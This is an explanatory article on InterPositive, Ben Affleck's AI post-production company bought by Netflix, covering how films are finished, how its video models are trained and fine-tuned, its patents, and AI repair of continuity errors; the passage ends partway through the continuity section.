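# InterPositive's AI post-production tools and their guardrails for artists

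## What InterPositive is and how a film is finished

InterPositive is a Los Angeles company that makes AI software for post-production, the stage of filmmaking that follows the shoot and includes editing, colour and visual effects. The actor and director Ben Affleck founded it in 2022 and sold it to Netflix in March 2026. The software trains a video model on footage a production has already shot, and the filmmakers then use that model to repair or alter their shots. In a video Netflix released with news of the sale, Affleck said filmmakers could use it to remove the wires on stunts, reframe a shot, get a shot the crew missed, shape the lighting and enhance backgrounds, according to Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026). The company is named after the interpositive, a positive copy of the camera negative from which film labs made further negatives to avoid repeatedly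 handling the original.

Affleck also says in Netflix's announcement of the deal, *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, that the tools contain "restraints" that keep creative decisions "in the hands of artists". Judging that claim requires some knowledge of who decides what on a film, and when.

### From the set to the finished cut

Suppose a script has a two-page scene set in a kitchen in the late afternoon. A woman tells her brother, who is drinking coffee, that she has sold their mother's house. At the end he jerks backwards and falls over in his chair. By the usual rule of thumb of one page per minute, the scene will run about two minutes on screen, but shooting it may take most of a day.

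The director and the cinematographer, who is in charge of camera and lighting, decide where to put the camera. They often start with a wide shot of the whole scene, then move in for a shot over the brother's shoulder towards the sister, the reverse of that, a close-up of each, and perhaps a shot of the cup alone. Each run of the camera is a take, and the director may want two takes of the wide shot and eight of the sister's close-up. All these angles and takes make up the scene's coverage, and the editor has to build the scene out of it. If nobody filmed the brother's face as he hears the news, the production can bring everyone back for a reshoot, or the editor can work around the missing shot.

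Lighting makes each new camera angle slow to set up. The gaffer, who heads the lighting crew, has to rearrange the lamps whenever the camera turns round, and the grips have to move the stands, screens and camera supports. Meanwhile, the daylight changes, and a window that was bright at two o'clock is dim by five.

The script supervisor notes on which word the brother lifts the cup, which hand he uses, and how full the cup is. If he uses his left hand in the wide shot and his right in the close-up, a cut between them will produce a continuity error, a visible mismatch between shots that are meant to show the same moment. For the fall, a stunt performer in a harness takes the actor's place, and a thin wire yanks him back. Everyone on set knows the wire will be visible in the shot, but they film it anyway because someone can remove it later.

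At the end of each shooting day, the camera crew hands over the dailies, the unedited footage from that day. An assistant editor matches picture to sound and sorts the takes, and the editor starts cutting, often before the shoot ends. For every line, the editor chooses a take and decides whether to show the person talking or the person listening. If a sister is explaining herself to her brother, staying on him can make it his scene. The best take of her close-up may well have a cup in the wrong place, and many editors will use it anyway and hope nobody notices. The director then works through the cut with the editor, and the producers and the studio give notes. Who has final say over the cut depends on the director's contract.

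Once they agree, the editor "locks" the picture and the remaining departments finish it. A visual effects supervisor sends the shot of the fall to effects artists, usually at an outside company, who erase the wire and fill in the wallpaper behind it. Film normally runs at 24 frames a second, so a three-second fall has 72 frames to clean. If there was a blue screen outside the window during filming, a compositor, who joins separately made images into one, replaces it with a garden.

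The colourist does the colour grading, generally with the cinematographer or director present. Grading first evens out the shots, so that a close-up filmed at five o'clock matches a wide shot filmed at two, and then gives the scene its overall look. A colourist can darken a wall or warm a face. Making sunlight come from the other side of the room is much harder, because the shadows are already part of the recorded image. That would require relighting, which means changing the apparent direction, strength or colour of light in existing footage. Sound editors and mixers finish the soundtrack in parallel.

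Producers divide all these people by a line on the budget sheet. Writers, directors, producers and lead actors go above the line, and crew, background actors, sets and visual effects go below it. In the kitchen scene, the gaffer, grips, script supervisor, effects artists and colourist are all below the line. The cinematographer and editor are too, so the line is a poor guide to who shapes a film creatively. Many below-the-line crew on American productions belong to the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE), whose members include camera operators, lighting and sound technicians, grips and script supervisors, according to Michigan Public. The union would not comment on the sale. The Next Web's *Netflix buys Ben Affleck’s AI filmmaking startup* (2026) pointed out that relighting, compositing and continuity are below-the-line work. Below-the-line workers currently do almost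 everything on Affleck's list.

### How a video model changes a shot

The common kind of AI video generator is a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from pictures. In training, software takes a real clip and mixes it with random static. A standard recipe is

noisy clip = √a × clip + √(1 − a) × noise

where a runs from 1 (the clip untouched) down to 0 (nothing but static). The network receives the noisy clip and the value of a, and its output is an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between that estimate and the noise that the software really added. To make a new clip, the software starts from pure static, subtracts a little of the estimated noise, and repeats, often for several dozen steps, until a picture is left. A video model works on many frames together, usually in compressed form, which helps a cup in the first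 frame to remain the same cup in the fortieth.

The network can also take a text prompt as input. Its training clips have captions, so it learns which pictures go with which words, and the prompt then guides each step of the noise removal. The prompt "a man falls off his chair in a kitchen" will produce a man and a kitchen, but the same prompt with different starting noise will produce a different man in a different kitchen. That may be good enough for a storyboard, but it is no use to an editor who needs a particular actor in a particular room, filmed from an angle that cuts together with the shots before and after.

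The same methods have much more information to work from when they edit existing footage. To erase a stunt wire, an artist or a program marks the pixels that the wire covers, and the model generates only those, leaving the rest of the frame as the camera recorded it. To change the whole picture, such as its lighting, the software can add enough noise to obscure the original's detail but not its layout, then remove the noise guided by a new description. The more noise it adds, the less of the original shot remains. Developers can also train a model on pairs of clips that show a shot before and after a change, so that the finished model takes the recorded shot as an input.

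Editing and generating therefore differ in degree. In either case, the model predicts the wallpaper behind the wire, and the result looks right because so much recorded wallpaper surrounds it. The less recorded picture there is to constrain the result, the more of the final image comes from the model.

Affleck said of his product in Netflix's video, "It's not about text-prompting or generating something from nothing," as quoted by Kulkarni in *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Filmmaking Startup InterPositive*. Press accounts agree with the first half, which is about how the user works. Fast Company's *Inside the acquisition of the Ben Affleck's AI company by Netflix* (2026) explained that filmmakers have to shoot much of their footage first, and the custom model is made from that footage. The second half is true in that the tools always have something to start from, but it doesn't mean they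 generate nothing. Netflix (2026) wrote in its April letter to shareholders that it had bought InterPositive to give its creators "a broader set of GenAI tools". Affleck's statement in the announcement mentions only a "model", without giving its type, so the description above is of the usual technology and not of InterPositive's own design.

### The company and its sale

In Netflix's announcement, Affleck says he watched AI arrive in film production in 2022 and saw that the models "came up short" for a filmmaker's purposes. He gathered a small team of engineers, researchers and creatives, and they shot their own training footage on a soundstage. The company worked in secret for about four years. Its original legal name was Fin Bone LLC, and Fast Company found that Fin Bone had applied for patents on AI filmmaking tools in the United States and abroad, with Affleck as the inventor. At a CNBC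 conference in 2024, Affleck called AI a "craftsman" rather than a "creative" and said it could not write Shakespeare, but The Next Web noted that he did not mention owning an AI company.

It is less certain who else owned InterPositive. Sheridan (2026), in *Ben Affleck Just Sold His ‘Stealth’ AI Startup to Netflix*, wrote that the investment firm RedBird Capital Partners backed the company, and that Affleck sought more money from venture capital firms and Hollywood studios in 2025. But Spangler and Durham, in *Netflix Could Pay as Much as $600 Million*, reported that neither Netflix nor Affleck had named any investor other than Affleck. RedBird's involvement is still plausible, because its founder, Gerry Cardinale, is also a partner in Affleck's production company.

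Affleck approached Netflix in the autumn of 2025, according to Deadline reporting relayed by The Next Web. Netflix announced the purchase on 5 March 2026. Affleck became a senior adviser, and the whole staff moved to Netflix. Most accounts put the staff at 16 people, though Bloomberg Law's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) puts it at "about a dozen". Netflix said that it would offer the tools to the filmmakers it works with and had no plans to sell them. In July, its co-chief executive Ted Sarandos told investors that it was still "early days" for results from the acquisition, Fortune (2026) reported.

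Netflix did not disclose a price when it announced the deal in March. Six days later, Bloomberg Law's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the deal, that the cash price was somewhat below $600 million and that the owners would earn more if the company met certain performance targets. In July, several reports, including The Express Tribune's *Ben Affleck's AI venture lands $587m Netflix payday after surprise acquisition* (2026), gave a more precise figure of $587 million, taken from a Netflix filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

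The price had been public since the first-quarter filing. Netflix's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its unaudited report for the three months to 31 March, records one completed acquisition, in March, for "approximately $587 million, consisting of cash consideration". The note does not name the company, but it is almost certainly InterPositive, since Netflix told shareholders in April that it had acquired InterPositive that quarter.

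The $587 million almost certainly includes little or none of the later payments. The note on the acquisition doesn't mention them, and the cash-flow statement in the same filing shows that Netflix spent $585.7 million on acquisitions during the quarter. Netflix had therefore paid nearly the whole price by the end of March, and the gap of about $1 million is small enough to be rounding or cash that came with the company. American accounting rules require a buyer to include the estimated value of promised future payments in the purchase price, but they treat a payment that depends on people staying in their jobs as wages, which would keep it out of this figure. If the $600 million that Bloomberg reported from anonymous sources was the ceiling for everything, the performance payments come to about $13 million at most.

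Even without them, Netflix paid nearly $37 million for each of the 16 employees. According to Sheridan, its largest completed purchase before that was the Roald Dahl Story Company, at roughly $700 million. Netflix could afford the deal, since it received a $2.8 billion termination fee in the same quarter, when Warner Bros. Discovery dropped its merger agreement with Netflix for a higher bid from Paramount.

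Affleck has other business with Netflix. In the week of the sale, Artists Equity, the production company he runs with Matt Damon, signed a multi-year agreement that gives Netflix the first chance at some of its films. According to Shepparton News, the agreement covers only films that go straight to streaming and leaves an existing arrangement with Sony Pictures in place. World Screen's *Netflix Inks First-Look Deal with Artists Equity* described the company as belonging to Affleck, Damon and Cardinale, and linked the deal to the success of *The Rip*, a thriller starring Affleck and Damon that spent three weeks at the top of Netflix's weekly chart after its January release. Netflix also planned to release *Animals*, which Affleck directed and stars in, later in 2026.

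Most of the public account of what the tools do comes from Affleck and Netflix. He sold the company to Netflix, advises Netflix and makes films for it, and Bloomberg's sources say he will earn more if InterPositive meets its targets. He may well mean what he says about protecting artists. He is one of several hundred film people who have signed up to the Creators Coalition on AI, a group that accepts the technology and asks for "responsible, human-centered innovation".

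## How the models are trained

InterPositive's tools depend on two sets of footage. The first is the soundstage dataset, which the company filmed itself to teach a video model general film technique. The second is a production's own dailies, which are used to train a copy of that model further for that production, creating a film-specific model. Many accounts of the company merge the two sets or mention only one.

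In his written statement in Netflix's announcement, Affleck describes filming a "proprietary dataset" on a soundstage under the conditions of a full production, and says the research that followed led to InterPositive's first model. He doesn't mention dailies. No Film School's *Ben Affleck's AI Startup Reportedly Cost Netflix $600 Million*, citing TechCrunch, reported that the software takes in raw dailies and builds a custom model to speed up visual effects, but didn't mention the soundstage. The Ankler's *Why Did Ben Affleck Start an AI Company in Secret?* also described models that InterPositive trains on "a production's own footage".

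Affleck says in the announcement that the company's datasets and models focus on "filmmaking techniques — rather than performances". That could well be true of the soundstage dataset, since a crew can film stand-ins while it changes lenses and lamps. But the claim can't hold for a film-specific model, which learns from dailies. The dailies of the kitchen scene are almost entirely two actors performing, so the model has to learn from their performances, even if nobody asks it to produce a new one.

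### From a base model to a film's own model

Affleck gave his fullest account of the training in an interview for GQ's podcast *One More Question*. Europa Press published parts of it in Spanish translation in October, in *Ben Affleck se revela como un entusiasta y experto en inteligencia artificial* (2026). Affleck said he filmed for about eight months with many cameras and a lot of equipment. The resulting dataset was for the last stage of training open models to carry out discrete tasks.

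InterPositive started with an open video model, one whose developer had already trained it and published its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) so that other people could download it and train it further. According to Europa Press, Affleck used a second company to create the dataset so that he would not have to train on other people's work. This applies only to the footage he added, because the developer had already trained the base model on whatever data it had collected.

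Affleck also gave an interview at Bloomberg's Screentime conference on 30 September, as Cheng (2026) reported in *Ben Affleck Walks Back Matt Damon's 'Claim' Netflix Demanded Plot Repetition*. A social-media summary of that interview gives the same eight months and the same open starting point, but it describes InterPositive as retraining only the last part of the model. This differs from last-stage training, which can change every weight in the network, because retraining only the last part leaves everything before it unchanged. Whoever wrote the summary may have confused the two. The GQ interview is better evidence because it quotes Affleck at length, though his English there has passed through a translator.

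Together, these statements and the press reports describe four stages. In the example of the film with the kitchen scene, the base model has already learned what kitchens, faces and afternoon sunlight generally look like from a large collection of captioned clips before InterPositive does anything. It can generate a kitchen, but not the one in the film.

InterPositive then trains the base model on the soundstage dataset. On a controlled stage, the crew can repeat an action and change one thing, which almost never happens on an ordinary shoot. They can film a woman at a table with the lamp on her left, move the lamp to her right, and film her again. That gives the model a "before" and an "after" to learn from. Several cameras can also film the same moment from different angles. Affleck has not described individual set-ups, so this account is an inference from his mentions of a controlled stage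 and many cameras. It also fits the title of one of his international patent applications, which is about training with "parameter variation".

Affleck told GQ that the training code and the inference code, which runs the finished model, were related and aimed at specific, real tasks. He probably meant that the company trains the model on the same kinds of tasks filmmakers will later use it for. For example, if an artist will give the model a shot with a thin strip missing, the developers can cut thin strips out of good footage during training and score the model by comparing its restoration with the original pixels.

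In the third stage, the model trains on the kitchen film's dailies and learns its two actors, its wallpaper and the look of the cinematographer's lenses. Neither Affleck nor Netflix has said how many hours of footage this takes, how long the training runs, or whether it can start before the shoot ends. Fast Company's account implies that filmmakers have to shoot much of the film before training can start.

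Finally, the filmmakers use the film-specific model in post-production, giving it a recorded shot and specifying a change. The model's weights ordinarily stay fixed at this stage, so it does not learn from its repairs unless the developers collect the results and train it again.

### How a clip gets its label

A model can learn what "50 mm lens" means only if some of its training clips come with that label. Ordinary captions don't help much, because someone who uploads a video will write that a man falls off a chair, but not which lens it was shot with.

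One of InterPositive's patents, US 12,511,904, covers a way to make such labels automatically by training a captioner, a model that receives video and writes a description of it. The film-industry analyst Stephen Follows (2026) read all 68 pages of the patent and listed six features that the captioner learns to recognise in *What does the patent behind Netflix's acquisition of Ben Affleck's AI company actually do?* The table applies them to an invented six-second clip from the kitchen scene, which shows the sister over the brother's shoulder while the camera moves slowly towards her.

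| Feature | What it records | Label for the kitchen clip |
|---|---|---|
| Focal length | The lens, which sets how wide the view is | 50 mm |
| Camera movement | How the camera travels or turns during the shot | Slow move forward |
| Depth of field | How much of the scene is in focus, from front to back | Shallow: the sister is sharp and the wallpaper is soft |
| Camera angle | Where the camera is relative to the subject | Slightly below her eyes |
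| Occlusion | Which objects partly block others | His shoulder hides the cup |
| Parallax | How much faster near objects shift across the frame than distant ones | His shoulder slides quickly, the wallpaper hardly at all |

In Follows' summary, the process starts with clips that already have some description or data attached. Software extracts frames and converts them into a form the model can process, and each frame is labeled with the features it shows. Six seconds of film at 24 frames per second has 144 frames, though a developer might keep only two per second, or 12 in total. A single frame is enough to label the angle or blur, but labels for movement and parallax have to draw on the sequence because they depend on changes between frames.

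The labels for the kitchen clip might then make up this caption: "Over-the-shoulder shot, 50 mm lens, slow move forward, shallow depth of field, slightly low angle, man's shoulder blocks the cup." In the usual training method, the captioner receives the frames and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The penalty for each word is

penalty = −ln(probability given to the correct word)

If the captioner gives the correct answer, "50", a probability of 0.2 because it rates "35" as more likely, the penalty is about 1.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, which falls to about 0.1 once the probability reaches 0.9. After training on many thousands of clips, the captioner can label footage that nobody has described, and the video model can train on those clips paired with their captions.

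A company has good reason to shoot training footage on its own soundstage, where the crew knows which lens is on the camera. Someone who labels a finished film by eye often has to guess the lens, because a face can fill the frame with either a long lens far away or a short lens close up.

Accurate labels also let the model learn how the features depend on one another. At ordinary distances, depth of field is roughly

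depth of field ≈ 2Ncu² / f²

where f is the focal length, u the distance to the subject, N the aperture setting, and c the largest blur spot that still looks sharp. With the sister two metres away, an aperture of f/2 and a blur limit of 0.025 mm, a 50 mm lens keeps about 16 cm in focus. A 25 mm lens at the same distance keeps about four times as much. A model that trains on correct labels can pick up this pattern without anyone giving it the formula. If a third of the lens labels are wrong, it will learn a muddier version, and its invented backgrounds may be too sharp or too soft for the shots around them.

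The labels also have to use consistent terms. If one person labels the kitchen clip "push in" and another labels it "dolly forward", the model has to learn that the two mean much the same thing. MovieLabs recommends its *Creative Vocabulary*, a set of shared film terms, for relabelling data with inconsistent terms and for finding film concepts that a training set has too little of. Affleck similarly says in the announcement that he wanted a vocabulary that matched the one cinematographers and directors already used.

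Published research suggests that the captioning method is realistic. *TimeChat-Captioner* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns video into something like a script, with separate fields for the time, the events and the visual background. Its description of one seven-second passage records both an overhead view of a white car driving in circles and what the driver says. *Shot by Shot* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes descriptions of films for blind viewers. The system estimates how large people appear in each shot and groups the shots into "threads". In one five-shot example, the first, third and fifth shots form one thread and the other two stand alone, a pattern an editor would recognise as cutting away from one view and returning to it.

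Xie and colleagues gave the film information to an existing model in its prompt rather than training a new one, so such labels can be useful before any fine-tuning. Neither paper tests InterPositive's captioner, and the company has released no figures on how often the captioner identifies the correct lens.

### Depth scans, synthetic clips and feedback

A camera records a room as a flat image, which loses the distance to each object. A cup 8 cm tall at one metre looks the same height in the frame as a cup 16 cm tall at two metres, so the model has to infer the cup's size and distance from other clues. LiDAR measures distance directly. The scanner sends out a pulse of laser light and times its return. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 20 nanoseconds has travelled six metres, to an object three metres away and back. Many thousands of pulses produce a three-dimensional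 map of the room.

US patent 12,322,036 is about training with such maps. *Training AI Models with Synthetic and Real-World Filmmaking Data* (2026), a page from Prosecution Insights, a service that tracks patent applications, reproduces the patent's main claims. The first claim covers a method with three inputs: two-dimensional video, LiDAR data on the same space, and a record of camera settings, composition and lighting. The software correlates the video with the LiDAR data and trains a model on the result. The stated aim is for the model to understand "spatial relationships and the physics of camera movement".

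Correlating them would mean matching each scanned point to the pixel where it appears. If the software knows the camera's position and lens, it can project the scan into the picture and attach a distance to each part of the frame. The brother's shoulder might be at 0.8 metres, the sister at two and the wallpaper at four. The video company Beverly Boy says in *10 Things to Know About Ben Affleck's AI Patent Filings* that the filings describe using this information to simulate dolly, crane and handheld shots and to adjust lighting after the shoot.

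The same article speculates that LiDAR scanners could become standard equipment on set. Most dailies come without a scan. A model could still apply what it learned about depth on the soundstage to a film without scans, but it would be estimating distances that a scan could have measured.

Developers can also use scans to create training data. Patent application 18/959,354 claims a method for generating synthetic data from LiDAR scans and filming information. A developer could build a digital copy of the kitchen from its scan and render it with every combination of ten camera moves, five lenses and four lighting plans. This would produce 200 clips, and every label would be exact because the software chose the settings. But rendered wallpaper tends to look slightly different from photographed wallpaper, and a model trained only on renders could reproduce that difference.

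The application's solution is to mix real footage with synthetic clips. Its first claim includes "raw daily footage annotated with second metadata", which means dailies with their own set of labels. This is the clearest sign in the patent record that Affleck planned to train on dailies. The claim covers training "one or more" models on both kinds of footage together, but it does not require the dailies to come from the film the model will be used on, so it does not quite describe a film-specific model.

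Another step in the claim is to receive feedback from actual film production and use it to update at least one model's parameters. The claim doesn't specify what counts as feedback. For example, an editor might reject a repaired shot because the cup has lost its handle, and the developers could use the rejected and corrected versions as a new training pair. This could affect only the kitchen film's own model, but if the developers updated a model that other productions also used, something from the kitchen film would pass into it. That is one reason it matters who controls the footage and the weights. Nothing public shows whether InterPositive's product learns from feedback.

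### What the patents can establish

Reports disagree on how many patents Affleck has. Beverly Boy counted 14 filings, of which three are granted US patents and 11 are international applications, a step towards seeking patents in individual countries. The count leaves out US patent 12,322,036, so he has at least four US patents. Patent numbers rise in order of issue, so this one was issued before the other three.

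| US number | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 12,322,036 | Training with LiDAR data | Granted before October 2025 |
| 12,438,995 | Combining video language models with AI for filmmaking | Granted October 2025 |
| 12,511,837 | Making video in predetermined styles | Granted December 2025 |
| 12,511,904 | Training a captioner to recognise cinematic features | Granted December 2025 |
| 18/959,354 (application) | Training on synthetic and real film data | Final rejection, as of 29 May 2026 |

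A video language model handles moving pictures and text together. Beverly Boy's article treats patent 12,438,995 as the core of the technology and says the system learns how a crew shot a scene as well as what is in it. The article attributes to this patent the same six features that Follows found in 12,511,904. Both patents may contain them, since Affleck's filings overlap a good deal. Such a model could plausibly be used to match a request in a cinematographer's own words, such as "slow push in on a 50", to the right kind of shot.

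The overlap is part of the reason the application was rejected. InterPositive filed it on 25 November 2024, relying on a provisional filing from that June, and Netflix now owns it. After cancelling three claims, the applicant amended seven in December 2025. The examiner still rejected all 17 that remained, according to Prosecution Insights.

One of the examiner's two main reasons was double patenting, the rule against using a second patent to extend protection for essentially the same invention. The examiner thought the claims were too close to patent 12,322,036 combined with ideas that others had already published. Someone who owns both patents can usually fix this by filing a terminal disclaimer, which makes the second patent expire with the first.

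The obviousness rejection is harder to overcome. The examiner found that a 2021 patent application by Gonsalves and others, combined with a publication on visual effects, would have led a skilled person to the method in Affleck's main claim. The application describes editing software that trains on the work of expert editors and adapts to its users. The examiner read some of the older work generously, treating data from expert editors' projects as equivalent to Affleck's "metadata related to professional filmmaking techniques", although Affleck's claim lists camera settings and lighting, which are decisions made on set.

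The applicant can continue after a final rejection by paying for another round of examination, usually with narrower claims, or by appealing. Prosecution Insights gives the application a 78% chance of success, but that figure is the same as the share of all the examiner's past cases that ended in a patent (366 of 471), so it reflects very little about this particular application.

None of this shows what is in the software Netflix now has. A US applicant doesn't need to sell or even build a product to receive a patent. The examiner checks whether the claimed method is new, useful, not obvious and described clearly enough for a skilled person to carry out. A patent lets its owner stop others from using the method, but the owner may never use it. A rejection for obviousness isn't evidence that the product doesn't work, because an obvious method can still work well.

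Affleck's patent filings do not always match the product. According to Beverly Boy, they describe a phone app that would make home videos look like feature films, with filters such as "Classic 70's mob movie". The app may once have been a serious plan, or patent lawyers may have included it to cover as many uses as possible, but Netflix says it has no plans to sell the tools. The filings' descriptions of labels and depth scans are a more believable guide to the product because they fit what Affleck says about the soundstage, but he has not confirmed that the current tools use either.

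### Fine-tuning in numbers

Both of InterPositive's training stages are forms of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The calculation is the same as in the original training of a diffusion model. What changes is the starting point. A new model's weights begin as random numbers, while fine-tuning begins with weights that already produce good pictures and moves them slightly:

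new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A weight's gradient measures how fast the error rises as the weight increases. If a weight is 0.82, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.0001, then the new weight is 0.81995. Training repeats this over many batches of clips.

Most of a large model's weights are in matrices, which are grids of numbers. A layer receives a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by a matrix, W, to get a new list. If both lists have 4,096 numbers, W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. A model has hundreds of these matrices, and adjusting them all takes a lot of memory because the training program must store several extra numbers for every weight it changes.

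One way to economise is to freeze most of the model and retrain only its last layers, which is what the social-media summary appears to describe. Another is low-rank fine-tuning. It leaves W frozen and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. A reduces the incoming list of 4,096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. The 16 is the "rank" of the correction. Together, A and B have 65,536 + 65,536 = 131,072 values, which is 1/128 of the number in W. Developers usually set B to zero at the start, so that W′ equals W and the model behaves as before until training begins.

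The saving comes from limiting the kinds of change that are possible. Take a 3 × 3 matrix and a correction of rank 1, with B = (1, 2, 0) as a column and A = (0.1, 0, −0.1) as a row. Their product is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The six numbers produce nine, but every row is a multiple of the same row. At rank 16, each row of the correction is a mixture of 16 basic rows. This is enough for many fine-tuning jobs, because adapting a capable model to a narrow task often takes only a small range of changes.

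To compare the methods across a whole model, suppose it has 40 layers, each with eight of these matrices. The sizes are invented but not unusual for a large network.

| What the developer trains | Values trained | Share of the model | File size at two bytes per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5.4 billion | 100% | 10.7 GB |
| Last four layers | 537 million | 10% | 1.1 GB |
| Rank-16 corrections in every layer | 42 million | 0.8% | 84 MB |

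Retraining the last four layers changes more values than low-rank corrections do, but all of those values are at the end of the network. If the earlier layers respond in almost the same way to the kitchen's striped wallpaper and a similar stripe in the hall, the last layers receive nearly identical information about both and will have trouble distinguishing them, however long training lasts. Low-rank corrections can also act in the earlier layers, where the model could learn to separate the two patterns. But they may be too restrictive if the new footage differs greatly from the base model's training data. The developer can raise the rank, which increases the number of trained values in proportion.

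InterPositive has not published its method, so it could be using either technique, both, or full retraining. Low-rank fine-tuning would suit a company that has to make a new model for every film. InterPositive could keep one copy of the model it trained on the soundstage, plus a small file of corrections for each production. Loading the kitchen film's file would give that film's model, and deleting the file would remove what training on the dailies had added. With full retraining, each film would need its own complete copy of the model.

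### Training on little footage

Affleck describes InterPositive's datasets as "deliberately smaller", and a film's dailies are small by the standards of video models. Training depends on variety, and dailies have much less of it than their frame count suggests. Sixty hours of footage at 24 frames a second is about 5.2 million frames, but eight takes of one close-up are nearly identical, with the same face, lens and wall.

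The danger is overfitting, in which a model reproduces particular training examples instead of learning what they have in common. Suppose the brother holds the cup in his left hand in nearly every take, and the editor wants to move it to his right to fix a continuity error with the wide shot. An overfitted model may keep putting the cup back in his left hand because it was trained on those dailies.

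A film-specific model is meant to memorise some details. The developers want it to reproduce the wallpaper exactly but stay flexible about which hand holds the cup, and the ordinary training error doesn't distinguish between the two. Captions that mention the hand may help the model learn that this detail can change. If the same hand holds the cup in every take, though, the captions provide no contrast to learn from, so it has to come from the soundstage footage or the base model.

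Researchers who train models on films have run into the same shortage. *Captain Cinema Narrative AI Is Revolutionizing Story Driven Movie Generation*, on joshuaberkowitz.us, describes two training methods used for Captain Cinema, a research system that generates short movies. In the first, the model starts with single images and then trains on gradually longer sequences. The second, dynamic stride sampling, changes where the training sequences fall on each pass through the data to guard against overfitting on a limited set of movies.

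A simple example shows why resampling helps. If a film of 1,000 shots is divided into groups of eight, always starting from the first shot, the model sees the same 125 sequences on every pass. If the starting point can move by one shot at a time, there are 993 possible sequences, so the model has far fewer chances to memorise any one of them. The new sequences still contain the same 1,000 shots, so resampling can teach the model more about how shots follow one another but not what a kitchen in the film looks like from an angle nobody filmed.

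The gains can still be considerable. According to joshuaberkowitz.us, Captain Cinema can recombine elements into new scenes and even move characters from one movie into another while keeping the pictures faithful. This is good evidence that training on films can teach a model to keep a character recognisable in a new setting. It is also a good reason to keep each production's model separate, since a model trained on several films might be able to put an actor into the wrong one. But Captain Cinema trains on more than one movie and makes new ones. InterPositive's film-specific model learns from a single production, and its results have to cut together with real shots from that production, where an editor will notice small continuity errors such as a cup handle that has moved by a centimetre.

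Developers normally check for overfitting by holding back some clips and measuring the model's error on them. If the error keeps falling on the training clips but starts to rise on the held-back ones, the model has begun to memorise. With dailies, developers need to choose the held-back clips carefully. If seven takes of the sister's close-up go into training and the eighth is the test, a model that has memorised the close-up will pass easily. A fairer test would hold back every take from one camera position and check whether the model can handle a view of the kitchen that wasn't in its training clips.

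A second risk is that the model forgets some of its earlier training. If the kitchen film is almost all handheld shots by lamplight, training on its dailies can weaken what the model learned on the soundstage about steady cameras and daylight, and the one sunny garden scene may come out worse than it would have before. A common remedy is to keep some of the older, more varied clips in the training set. The rejected application claims something close to this, with synthetic clips and labelled dailies in the same set. Low-rank corrections also help because they leave the original weights unchanged. For the garden scene, the developers could turn the corrections down or switch them off, though the model would then be less adapted to this particular film.

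## Correcting recorded shots: continuity, wires and lighting

Affleck and the press credit InterPositive's tools with three repairs to shots that were mostly recorded as wanted: putting back a prop that moved between takes, erasing a stunt wire, and correcting the light. The evidence for these repairs is uneven. Affleck named wires and lighting in Netflix's video. His written statement for Netflix also mentions "incorrect lighting", but its closest reference to continuity is the phrase "editorial consistency". Follows lists continuity among the company's aims. No Film School's *Ben Affleck’s $600M Bet on AI* describes a coffee cup that moved between takes, but this example seems to be the site's own.

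InterPositive has not published the steps its software takes or any test of the results. Researchers, some of them at Netflix, have described comparable methods in detail. Their tests show what these techniques can do but don't measure how InterPositive's versions perform.

### A cup that moved between takes

In the wide shot of the kitchen scene, the brother's cup is near his right hand. In the eighth take of his sister's close-up, filmed over his shoulder, the cup is 20 cm further left. That take has her best performance, and the editor wants to cut to it directly from the wide shot.

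The cheapest fixes are made in the edit. The editor can use another take, put a shot of the brother's face in between, or enlarge the close-up until the cup is out of frame. Otherwise, a visual effects artist paints tabletop over the cup and adds a cup in the right place, usually copied from another take. If a sleeve passes in front of the cup, the artist also has to rotoscope the sleeve, which means outlining it frame by frame, and a four-second shot has 96 frames.

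An AI repair involves much the same jobs, but software does more of each.

The software may start by finding the continuity error. Subtracting one frame from another helps somewhat when both come from the same camera position, but a wide shot and a close-up differ in nearly every pixel. For those, the software can compare where objects sit on a table. Converting the flat tabletop in a picture into an overhead plan takes a formula with eight unknowns. Each point with a known position on the table supplies two equations, so four points are enough, provided no three are in a line. Suppose the plan puts a cup 40 cm from the table's left edge in the wide shot and 20 cm from it in the close-up. If the method is accurate to about 2 cm, a 20 cm difference means the cup has moved.

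That is a continuity error only if both frames show the same moment. If the brother slides the cup across the table between two lines, its position should change, so the software also has to match frames to dialogue. It is unclear whether InterPositive's tools look for mismatches or rely on an editor to point them out. The captioner in its patent could not find this error on its own, because none of its labels gives a prop's position on a table.

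Next, the software needs a mask, which marks the cup's pixels in every frame. If the mask misses part of the cup's rim, a thin sliver of it may remain in the shot. In *BeyondMasks*, Ekin, Sanli and colleagues (2026) made masks for a large test of object removal, using a method that would also suit a film. Annotators clicked on points inside and outside the object in the first frame, and a segmentation model drew its outline. A tracking program carried the outline through the clip while the annotators occasionally corrected it, and a second person checked the result.

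Removing the cup leaves a hole, which is best filled with real footage. If the camera moves during the shot, other frames will show some of the table behind the cup, but not the wood directly under it unless somebody lifts the cup. The film's other footage helps most here, because takes where the cup stood elsewhere show that patch of wood. Software can line up a frame from one of those takes, match its brightness to the shot and copy the patch across. If no usable frame exists, a diffusion model has to generate the wood grain, and a film-specific model has at least trained on pictures of this table.

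If the cup hid half of the sugar bowl, the bowl is harder to restore than the wood grain, because it has a definite shape and small mistakes are easier to notice. *DualEraser* (2026), which presents a system for removing objects and their effects, reports that when its system removes an object, another object that was partly behind it can come back with breaks in its structure.

The software then has to put the cup where it belongs. The best source is another take from the same camera position, in which the lens, angle and focus already match. If the cup has to come from a different distance, its size must change:

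height in the frame = constant × real height / distance from the camera

A cup that is 400 pixels tall at one metre should be 320 pixels tall at 1.25 metres. The sister is in focus at two metres, so a cup that moves closer to her should also be a little less blurred. The coffee has to be at the right level for that line of the script.

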